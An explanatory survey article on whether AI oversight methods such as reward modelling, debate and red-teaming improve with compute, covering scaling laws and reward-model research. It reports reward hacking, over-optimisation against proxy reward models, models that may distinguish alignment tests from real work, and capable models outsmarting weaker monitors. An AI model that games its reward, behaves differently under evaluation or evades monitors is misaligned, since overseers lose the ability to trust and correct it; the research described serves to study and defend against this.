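# Whether more compute improves AI oversight and evaluation methods

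## What it would mean for oversight to improve with compute

AI oversight is the supervision and testing of AI systems, which includes scoring their answers, checking their reasoning, and looking for inputs that make them fail. As these systems take on tasks that people find slow or hard to check, developers hand more of the checking to other AI models. Models generally get better with more compute, so oversight might improve as AI capabilities have, through more spending on compute. Its gains might instead come mainly from people working out better procedures for the models to follow. In the first case developers can plan by setting aside a budget, but in the second they need researchers to work out those procedures before the systems to be overseen arrive.

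### Compute, scaling laws and three methods of oversight

Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses. Developers use training compute to adjust a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) as it learns from a great many examples. The finished model uses inference compute to answer questions, and it uses more when it writes out a longer chain of reasoning or attempts the same question several times. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that using more training compute continues to produce better models, and that using more inference compute to work through intermediate steps before answering has brought especially large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

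A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to gains of this sort. The most familiar form is a power law, error = a·C^(−b), where C is compute, a is the error at C = 1 and b determines how fast the error falls. Each doubling of compute multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). On a plot with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line whose height depends on a and whose steepness depends on b. When b is small, reducing the error takes much more compute. At b = 0.10, for example, halving the error takes 1,024 times the compute. Many fits also add a constant for the error that no amount of compute removes.

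Reward modelling, debate and red-teaming are the oversight methods that come up most often in discussions of this question. In reward modelling, people compare pairs of answers, and a developer trains a reward model to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then uses its scores to train another model, called the policy, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely through trial and error. Extra compute can be used to make the reward model larger or to let it reason before it scores. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Proponents hope that picking the better argument is easier than finding the answer unaided. Extra compute can be used to train stronger debaters or run more rounds. Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail, done to measure or repair the failure.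 With extra compute, a red-teamer can make more attempts or train a better attacker.

All three also include a lot of "structure", which here means the roles, rules, word limits, scoring rubrics and test environments that somebody had to design.

### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument that compute matters more than design. Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform, by a wide margin, methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to work as if the available compute were fixed, which leaves human knowledge as almost the only thing they can add. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more compute becomes available.

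By Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helped at first in each of his cases, but progress then levelled off until a breakthrough came from scaling up either search (working through large numbers of possibilities) or learning. Most chess researchers were pursuing methods based on human understanding of the game when a program using massive, deep search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Go followed some twenty years later, with programs that also learned to estimate how promising a position was by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

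Sutton's argument counts against building human knowledge into oversight procedures, but it need not count against structure, so it doesn't follow that carefully designed procedures will lose to bigger judges. Self-play is itself designed, since somebody decided that a program should play a copy of itself, under the rules of the game, and learn from who won. Sutton still counts it among the general methods, and it meets his criterion because the design contains no advice about how to play well and more compute allows more games to learn from. Debate is similar, in that people set the roles, the order of turns and the judge's task, and the models supply the arguments. A rubric that lists twenty known faults is also structure, but of the kind Sutton warns against, because it contains what its writers already knew and checking twenty items takes roughly the same computation however large the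 budget.

A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *A Better Lesson* that the human contribution does not go away. His main example is the convolutional network, then celebrated for its success in image labelling. It works because people designed its front end to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. When designers leave such knowledge out, Brooks argues, they put it back through the labels on massive training sets, or through the choice of network and training regime. He would compare methods by everything they require, including human ingenuity. His warning also applies to oversight, where a reward model can look purely learned even though people chose what the raters saw and how they were to compare it.

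*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) suggests a way to make the dispute measurable. The essay treats performance as a function of compute and structure, and defines a structure's scalability as how performance rises with compute while the structure stays fixed. It acknowledges that it has no strong evidence for the shapes of the curves. Its historical point is harder to dismiss, which is that search and learning only became practical because people found structures that narrowed an impossibly large space of options. On this view, the question about any structure is whether it scales. Hyung Won Chung, a researcher at OpenAI, has a similar working rule, quoted in Martin (2025), which is to add the structure that present compute and data call for and remove it later, because the shortcut becomes a bottleneck. If Chung is right, a finding that some structure helps an overseer holds for the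 compute budget at which it was tested, and may reverse at a larger one.

### Two lessons for safety research

Two posts on the forum LessWrong apply the argument to AI safety and reach different advice. In *The Sweet Lesson*, from May 2025, Jesse Hoogland, then executive director of the research group Timaeus, argues that solutions to AI safety should themselves scale with compute. He wants debate protocols in which longer and deeper debates give more confidence that training is encouraging honesty, and tests between a red team and a blue team in which longer play gives a more reliable estimate of how likely a scheming model is to succeed. He adds that the limit a procedure approaches as compute grows must be safe. Theory should study that limit, while experiments check whether the assumptions hold in practice, such as whether learning has converged. This condition rules out even a reward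 model that predicts its raters perfectly, because it would still pass on every mistake they make.

One reader objected, half in jest, that this is why people call it "scalable" alignment, and asked what was new. The reply under the post distinguishes two aims. Scalable oversight aims to extend human-quality oversight to systems that are better than humans. The other aim is to convert compute reliably into better-behaved systems. Techniques such as debate often do both, but researchers have mostly hoped for the second without stating it or making it a requirement. A method could work on superhuman systems without improving with more compute, or improve steadily with compute without ever working on superhuman systems.

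In the older post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue that safety researchers should work on problems that scale does not solve. Citing the benchmark comparison in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), they argue that some safety properties improve as models become more capable, so those problems will shrink whether or not safety researchers work on them. They expect that safety work may have only a small compute budget if AI systems come to automate AI research, and they do not want it used on goals that amount to making models smarter. They also distrust verbal arguments about which problems will persist and ask for measurement instead, though they grant that the answers can change, since truthfulness looked less tied to scale in weaker models than it does now.

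Hoogland notes in his post that Ren and his co-authors are choosing problems, whereas he is describing what a solution should look like. One can accept both claims and look for methods that turn compute into progress on the problems that general capability doesn't solve. The claims conflict over methods that improve only because the underlying models do, such as a judge that gets more accurate with every new release. Such a method is welcome by Hoogland's standard, but by that of adamk and colleagues it is work that capabilities researchers would have done anyway.

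Stephen McAleer takes a position close to Hoogland's in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* (Brown and McAleer), a talk that Noam Brown gave on his behalf. McAleer thinks it is futile to train a model at length by reinforcement learning and then add a little alignment training at the end, partly because the model may learn to tell the alignment exercises from real work. He proposes devoting a lot of compute to the overseer as well, with one model learning to detect when another is gaming its task while an adversary learns to fool the detector. The talk acknowledges that this contest needs a ground truth to establish when the detector has been fooled. The compute therefore improves robustness where reliable answers exist, and one can only hope that this robustness carries over to areas where they don't.

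### Four questions

"Does oversight improve with compute?" runs together several claims, and the evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the next.

1. Does the method improve as its own compute grows? A test holds the procedure fixed, raises the budget and records the error.
2. Does its structure help at equal cost? Two debaters who speak three times each produce six speeches before the judge reads anything. A fair rival gets the same compute, perhaps as repeated verdicts followed by a vote. If debate wins only against a single quick verdict, the win may belong to the spending.
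3. Does that help grow or shrink as compute rises? This takes equal-cost comparisons at several budgets, far enough apart to reveal a trend.
4. Does the method keep pace with the model it oversees? Here there are two budgets, the overseer's and the other model's, and an overseer can improve every year while falling further behind.

Equal cost in the second question means equal compute. It leaves out the designers' labour, which Brooks would insist on counting.

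### Level, slope and ceiling

An invented example shows why the second and third questions can have opposite answers. Suppose method A, which has some designed structure, has an error rate of 0.5·C^(−0.05), and method B, which lacks that structure, has an error rate of C^(−0.10). At C = 1 the structure halves the error. But B's error falls faster as C grows, and the curves cross when 0.5 = C^(−0.05), at C = 2^20, or about a million.

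| Compute C | Error of A | Error of B | Compute B needs to match A, as a multiple of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1,024 |
| 2^10 (about a thousand) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 32 |
| 2^20 (about a million) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 1/1,024 |

A team that ran its experiments between C = 1 and C = 1,000 would correctly find A ahead at every budget it tried. The narrowing gap would be the only sign that B later overtakes A, and noisy data could hide it. If the structure had halved the error without changing the exponent, giving 0.5·C^(−0.10), B would need 1,024 times the compute to match it at every budget, so B would never catch up at equal compute. Structure can change a curve's starting level or its slope, and a comparison at one budget cannot distinguish the two.

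Research on AI capabilities has found both kinds of change. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported power-law gains from larger training sets in every domain it covered, and found that better network designs and training algorithms shifted the level but did not change the exponent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, found an important exception. It compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM, using the measure in the table's last column, which it calls compute-equivalent gain. The LSTM used compute 7.9 times less efficiently at a fairly easy target and 29 times less efficiently at a harder one. Most later refinements of the Transformer barely changed the slope. The models had at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the much larger gains the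 paper infers for bigger budgets are extrapolations. Still, the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, so its human-designed structure increased the slope, whereas structure reduces the slope in the invented example.

Many measures of oversight, such as a judge's accuracy, cannot rise above 100 per cent, so a third quantity also matters, the ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to the results of reinforcement learning experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time: score = s + (t − s)/(1 + (m/C)^k). Here C is compute, s is the starting score, t is the ceiling, m is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and k sets how steeply the score rises. Some design choices mainly made the score rise faster, while others changed the ceiling.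 Using higher numerical precision in the network's final layer, for example, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. As in the invented example, some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones.

It is hard to see a ceiling in advance. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the plateau usually appears only after the point where most training runs end, and a straight line against the logarithm of compute also fits the earlier results very closely. Forecasts from both the straight line and a curve that levels off held up well to about twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. An oversight method that is still improving at the end of an experiment may therefore be close to its limit or far from it.

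The fourth question needs one more term in the example. If the overseer's error also rises with D, the compute behind the model it oversees, the error becomes D^h·C^(−0.10). At h = 0.10, the overseer's compute must grow as fast as D to hold the error steady. At h = 0.20, it must grow with the square of D, a hundredfold for every tenfold increase, which no developer could sustain for long. At h = 0.05, about threefold is enough. In their talk on high-compute alignment, McAleer and Brown disagree about how hard oversight becomes as models improve. McAleer expects capable models to outsmart the smaller, more trustworthy models that monitor them, which implies a high h. Brown thinks a weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one, because monitoring is easier than the work being monitored. The talk offers no measurement that would settle the disagreement.

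## Reward models made larger or given more time to reason

Reward modelling is the closest of the three methods to ordinary model training, so it is the most likely to follow the scaling laws found for AI capabilities. Researchers have plotted how reward models change as they get larger or reason for longer, but not all of these curves measure how well the model judges.

### From pairs of answers to a score

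To build a scalar reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training on people's comparisons then pushes the score of the preferred answer in each pair above the other's. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

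P = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. The loss for a pair, which training tries to make small, is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice.

Suppose the model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The formula then gives A a 73 per cent chance of being the preferred answer. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, in which case training raises B's score relative to A's. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same result. If more training widens the difference from 1 to 3, the loss on a correctly judged pair falls from 0.31 to 0.05, but the model still ranks the same answer first.

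A generative reward model writes text, usually some reasoning about the answers followed by a verdict or a score for each. It can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer or by judging the same answers several times. A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing.

### Larger scalar models

Human comparisons are expensive, which limits how much data a larger reward model can learn from. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, instead used votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange to train scalar models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of posts. They then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on test sets made by others. Where the worse answer contained a planted error or missed the point, the loss fell as a power law for every size of model. Where one answer was objectively correct, as in mathematics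 or code, the smallest model improved on none of the tests, the 7-billion model got worse on some of the harder ones, and the 72-billion model improved on all of them.

On tests of subjective preference, more training data brought no improvement at any model size, and the loss sometimes rose. Style may be part of the explanation, because many raters favour long, heavily formatted answers and the models relied on these features less as they grew. After a statistical correction for style, the 72-billion model generally did better than the 7-billion one, but extra data still didn't help, and Wang and colleagues don't settle why. Clear scaling therefore appeared only on questions where somebody could establish which answer was better.

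The researchers also chose which website the training data came from. In a trial with 800,000 pairs from each site, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, a widely used preference test, when trained on StackExchange, 77.0 when trained on Reddit and 69.0 when trained on Quora. The trial used only one model size, so it can't show whether the source also affects how much performance improves with model size.

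Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, did without human preferences altogether in the first and largest stage of training. Their method, POLAR, starts from a pool of different language models answering the same prompts. Each training example contains two answers from one model, A1 and A2, and one from another model, B1. The reward model scores A1 together with A2, then A1 together with B1, and learns to give the first pair the higher score. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss again:

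loss = −ln(1/(1 + e^(−(r(A1, A2) − r(A1, B1))))).

In the first stage of training, nobody has to decide which answer is better, so developers can generate as much data as they can afford. In a short second stage, people rank three answers to a prompt, and the reward model learns to score the pair of best and second-best answers above the pair of best and worst. Once trained, the model compares a new answer with a reference answer of the kind the developer wants. People designed the training objective and must also supply the reference answers.

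Dou and colleagues trained five models of 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted two power laws to the loss on held-out examples:

- L = 0.9·N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters (R² = 0.9886)
- L = 2.4·C^(−0.0342), where C is training compute (R² = 0.9912)

An R² so close to 1 means the fitted line passes very near the measured points, but its slope is shallow. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.0342), or 0.924, a cut of 7.6 per cent. Halving the loss would take about 630 million times the compute. The formulas also have no term for a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and results from models spanning only a factor of twenty in size reveal little about whether one exists.

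### Whether a lower loss means better judgement

POLAR's fitted loss measures how well the reward model identifies answers from the same source. That skill might help it judge quality, but no fitted law connects the two. Dou and colleagues also built models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The larger should have a loss about 6 per cent lower by their formula, but the two performed similarly on preference tests. On science and technology questions, for example, they beat the best rival by 24.9 and 26.2 percentage points respectively.

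The larger reward model did produce better policies when used for reinforcement learning. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, the average score over 20 capability benchmarks was 52.7 with the small reward model and 56.3 with the large one. For three other policies, the large model's advantage was 0.5 to 2 points. Dou and colleagues conclude that preference tests miss real differences between reward models.

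They also tried leaving out the first stage. Preference scores stayed competitive, but the policies suffered. With InternLM3-8B as the policy, the results were:

| Reward model | With first stage | Without first stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters | 62.6 | 59.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 63.2 | 60.8 |

The small model with the first stage beat the large one without it, so here the stage helped more than a fourfold increase in size. Increasing the size still helped in both cases, adding 0.6 points with the first stage and 1.3 without it. Removing the stage also removed its compute, so the comparison can't show whether the stage helped because of its training objective or the extra compute. POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model trained better policies than a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model in all four cases, by 2 to 7 points, which is some evidence for the objective, though POLAR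 had reference answers to work from.

Other work supports the doubts about preference tests. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters under one reinforcement learning recipe. Larger reward models produced policies that did better on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, and the largest gave about 3 per cent higher accuracy than the smallest on competition mathematics. On code, the choice of reward model made less than 1 per cent difference. However, a higher RewardBench score did not reliably mean a better policy, perhaps because most of the scores were already above 90. Leading models scored much lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor. Scores on the old and new tests also agreed less well for outside models than for models the RewardBench 2 team had trained, which may mean that outside developers had tuned theirs to the old test. Benchmark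 accuracy can therefore level off because the test has become too easy, or rise because developers have tuned their models to it.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained generative reward models to compare two answers by following a set procedure. The model first classifies the question as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning question, it works out its own solution and checks both answers against it. For a chat question, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria and applies it to both answers. When comparing two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms, the model gave accuracy 40 per cent of the weight and marked down the list that included atypical symptoms. To teach the procedure, Chen and colleagues first trained the models to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched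 the label and −1 for any other.

They built two series. One began from ordinary instruction-following models, the other from models that had already been trained to reason. These are their average scores on three preference benchmarks:

| Parameters | From instruction-following models | From reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 73.9 | 69.2 |
| 14 billion | 77.8 | 79.6 |
| 32 billion | 81.2 | 81.5 |

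In the first series, Chen and colleagues also found that larger models gained proportionally more from the training. They drew a straight line through the three gains, extended it to 3 and 72 billion parameters, and wrote that the results "strongly support a scaling law". Three points are weak evidence for a law, because a straight line has two adjustable numbers and so only one point could contradict it. Extrapolation would have failed in the second series, where the score rose 10.4 points from 7 to 14 billion parameters. The same gain per doubling would have predicted about 92 at 32 billion, but the actual score was 81.5.

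*RM-R1* contrasts this growth with two families of scalar models in which the smaller model has the higher average score. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model averages 77.5 and its 27-billion model 73.8, while InternLM2's 7-billion model averages 73.9 and its 20-billion model 73.6. A bigger reward model therefore isn't automatically better, even when the same team makes both. But these results don't show that size is useless to scalar models. The two Skywork models are built on language models from different companies, so more than size changed between them, and the InternLM2 gap is only 0.3 points. In both families, the larger model also scores higher when RewardBench is considered by itself.

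Longer reasoning also helped. A 14-billion-parameter model became more accurate as its output limit rose from 512 to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). But Chen and colleagues trained a separate version at each limit, so training compute rose along with inference compute, and the improvement can't be attributed to longer reasoning alone.

The ablations, tests that remove one component at a time, separate the effect of the design from that of the training, but only at 32 billion parameters. On RewardBench the original model scored 85.8. Reinforcement learning raised this to 89.5, adding rubrics to 90.1, sorting questions into two types to 90.8, and imitating stronger models to 91.4. The two designed instructions, the rubrics and the sorting, thus account for 1.3 of the 5.6 points gained. A second ablation trained the same 32-billion model to give verdicts without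 reasoning, and its average over the three benchmarks was 77.4 instead of 81.2. That is close to what the 14-billion model achieved with reasoning, so reasoning helped roughly as much as doubling the model's size, though it required writing much more text for every verdict. Without ablations at 7 and 14 billion parameters, it is unknown whether the growth with size depends on the rubrics.

### Many judgements from one model

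In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used extra compute to have a reward model judge the same answers several times. Their DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters, reads a question and its candidate answers and writes principles for judging them. It then criticises the answers by those principles and gives each a mark from 1 to 10. For each new judgement, the procedure shuffles the answers and samples again, which usually produces different principles. An answer's final score is the sum of its marks. If three judgements give one answer 8, 6 and 9 and another 7, 7 and 6, the first wins by 23 to 20, although the second judgement favoured the other.

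Some judgements are poor, so Liu and colleagues trained another model to filter them. This scalar "meta" reward model reads a written judgement and predicts whether it picked the right answer. The procedure discards the lower-scoring half of the judgements and adds up the marks from the rest.

The average scores on their preference benchmarks were:

| Judgements per question | Sum of marks | With the filter | Without principles |
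|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no randomness | 69.9 | – | 67.5 |
| 1, sampled at random | 67.9 | – | – |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 | 68.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 | – |

Liu and colleagues measure the gain from voting against a single judgement sampled with randomness, so 32 votes add 3.1 points. However, someone who wanted only one judgement would switch off the randomness and get 69.9. Compared with that score, using 32 times the compute adds 1.1 points without the filter and 2.9 with it. Most of the gain from plain voting comes from the first eight judgements, and the next 24 add 0.4 points.

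The filter is the clearest example here of added structure saving more compute than it uses. Eight filtered judgements score higher than 32 unfiltered ones. Even if reading a judgement took as much compute as writing one, the filtered procedure would use about half as much compute, not counting the filter's training. The filter also doubled the gain from increasing the number of judgements from 8 to 32, from 0.4 to 0.8 points, but a difference that small needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

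The principles raised the model's score but hardly changed how much it gained from voting. Removing them lowered the score by 2.4 points for a single judgement without randomness and by 2.6 points for eight votes. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, seems to matter more to the gain from voting. The model scored 67.8 on one sampled judgement before this stage and almost the same after it, but eight votes raised the score to only 69.3 before the stage, compared with 70.6 after it.

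Liu and colleagues also found that, on RewardBench, 32 plain votes from the 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version, and eight filtered votes did better. The smaller model takes less compute to train, but the 32 plain votes take more at inference. They involve 864 billion parameter uses for each token of judgement, while the larger model activates only some of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Longer reasoning did not make up for a lack of training in how to judge. On a sample of 300 questions, DeepSeek-R1, known for its long chains of thought, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that had learned to write judgements.

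### Dividing compute between the policy and its feedback

A developer could spend money on the policy instead of on better feedback. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared these options for mathematics at inference in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. One method samples many solutions and takes the most common answer. The other samples fewer, has a generative reward model check each several times, and takes the one with the highest score. Earlier comparisons had given both methods the same number of solutions, which favoured the reward model. In the main experiment, a check could be up to twice as long as a solution, so generating a solution and checking it 32 times took 65 times as much compute as generating it alone.

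At small compute budgets, majority voting did better than the reward model given equal compute. The reward model needed 8 times as much compute to match the vote and 128 times as much to improve on it by 3.8 per cent. But voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, while checking continued to help, and on a harder set of problems checking nearly doubled the score at 256 times the compute. Where checking is worthwhile, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. A developer with ten times the budget should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each about 2.5 times as often. Training the model to check also reduced the compute it needed by a factor of up to 16, so the budget at which checking becomes the better choice isn't fixed. Majority voting works only where answers can match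 exactly, so it can't be used for essays or advice.

There is less evidence on the effect of giving reward models more compute during training. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between generating solutions, updating the policy and running the reward model. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with simple rules as the reward, scores on that reward were highest with about 72 per cent of the compute used for updates. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scored intermediate steps, the figure was about 44 per cent, because the reward model also used compute. The reward model made almost no difference on the final test of 500 problems. The best policy solved 71.4 per cent when trained with it and 70.8 per cent when trained with a rule that checked only the final answer, a difference of three problems. Wilhelm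 and Kao ran few repetitions and claim no general rule.

Creative writing has no such rule. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and policies with 0.6 to 8 billion on this task. A fixed 32-billion-parameter reference model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the stories on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 136 points means winning about 69 per cent of the time. With judges that gave a verdict without reasoning, doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 points, and doubling the judge's size with a gain of 136. The judge's size still mattered when it exceeded the policy's. A 4-billion policy with a 14-billion judge reached 1,630, almost the same as the 1,645 reached by an 8-billion policy with a 4-billion judge.

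Raychev and colleagues present these figures as a description of 16 runs and warn against using them to allocate compute. Doubling the policy doesn't take the same amount of compute as doubling the judge, because training has to update the policy but only has to run the judge. A larger policy also takes more compute whenever people use it after training, whereas a larger judge adds compute only during training. A larger judge could therefore be the better use of compute even if each doubling brings a smaller gain.

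Their other result counts against giving judges more time to reason. On fixed pairs of stories, judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size. Yet judges without reasoning trained better policies in seven of eight matched settings, five of them by a margin larger than the estimated uncertainty. Even within one training run, a judge that was 79.2 per cent accurate trained a better policy than a later version that was 82.3 per cent accurate. Reasoning may not explain the difference, because the two kinds of judge learned by different methods, and the reference model, which also gives verdicts without reasoning, may share preferences with the judges that don't reason. When another model compared 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by judges without reasoning won 42, close to half.

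Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that the benchmark gains of *RM-R1* or DeepSeek-GRM would carry over to training. As a policy trains, its answers become less like the pairs its judge learned from. Researchers studying this problem fit a different kind of curve. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits one for the true reward a policy gains when a smaller, imperfect model scores its answers.

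## Optimising against an imperfect reward model

A reward model that judges almost every answer correctly can still train a policy to give bad answers. Suppose the model is right about all but one answer in 10,000, and gives that one a higher score than any other. The fault would barely affect its measured accuracy on randomly chosen answers. In best-of-n sampling, however, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. At n = 10, the chance of keeping an overrated answer is 0.1 per cent. At n = 10,000, it is 63 per cent. The extra compute makes the search better at finding both good answers and the reward model's mistakes.

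Over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, means pushing a policy so hard towards a proxy score that true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Both reinforcement learning and best-of-n can cause this, and both use compute for the policy's search rather than for the overseer.

### A model in place of human raters

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of more answers than they can afford to have people rate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised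 a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure how true quality changed.

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy's top choice was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, at 0.95 and 0.55. Results for single questions vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, so it is imperfect too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the gap between the gold scores and what people want.

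### Where true reward peaks

Their curves need a measure of how far optimisation has moved the policy from where it started. They use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of

log(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting policy),

with natural logarithms. It is 0 if nothing has changed. If every answer the new policy gives is eight times as likely as before, it is log 8, or about 2.1. KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues work with its square root, d.

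For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n−1)/n. If we rank the starting policy's answers by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a random answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the rank of the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The KL is therefore the average of log n + (n−1)·log u over the best of n, for which log u averages −1/n. This assumes that no two answers tie. Best-of-n changes a policy less if the policy often repeats answers, so *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists the formula as an upper bound.

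Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average gold score at 0 and found that the true reward R then followed two laws:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α determines how fast true reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the slope of true reward is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). The gain peaks there at α²/(4β), and true reward returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gain there is β times that distance, and true reward returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

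Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as round numbers for best-of-n:

| Samples n | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Going from 10 samples to 10,000 takes 1,000 times the compute and leaves true reward slightly lower. The decline is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples. With these coefficients, true reward would fall back to zero at about 24 million samples.

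Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the prediction held, which is an unusually strict test. The reinforcement learning law can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite, but it has proved useful beyond the setting it was made for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the law also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation.

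### How the curve changes with the reward model's size

As the proxy reward model grew, β fell smoothly under both methods. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly, but for reinforcement learning a single α fitted every proxy size. The changes were roughly logarithmic in the parameter count, so each doubling of the reward model's size changed a given coefficient by about the same amount.

In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.125 raises the true reward at 147 samples from 1.0 to 1.5. The peak doubles to 2.0, but reaching it would take 24 million samples. Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to β, because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. With α = 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

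Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by different kinds of error. If the proxy's score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, only part of each gain in score would be real. If the noise varied as much as the true reward, that part would be half. But true reward would never fall, so this kind of noise can't explain why it peaks and then declines. They attribute the decline mainly to the policy drifting away from the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the proxy would reward length even in answers far longer than any it was trained on. On this reading, larger reward models have a lower β because their scores stay more accurate on unfamiliar answers.

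The trend can't continue indefinitely, because a β that fell by the same amount with every doubling in size would eventually reach zero, and over-optimisation would then disappear. All the proxies were also smaller than the gold model and learned from its noiseless labels, which is much easier than learning what people want.

A 6-billion-parameter policy did not exploit the reward model any more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one did. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison covers only two sizes, however, and Gao and colleagues warn that their scaling laws may break down once policies can manipulate a reward model deliberately.

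Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. In these experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve true reward at any given KL divergence. Stopping early helps only if the developer knows roughly where true reward peaks, which the proxy score doesn't show. In simulations in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a verifier accepted more and more answers while the share that were correct eventually fell. Separate audits of the accepted answers revealed this decline, and wider audits left fewer hacks.

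### How much optimisation the data can support

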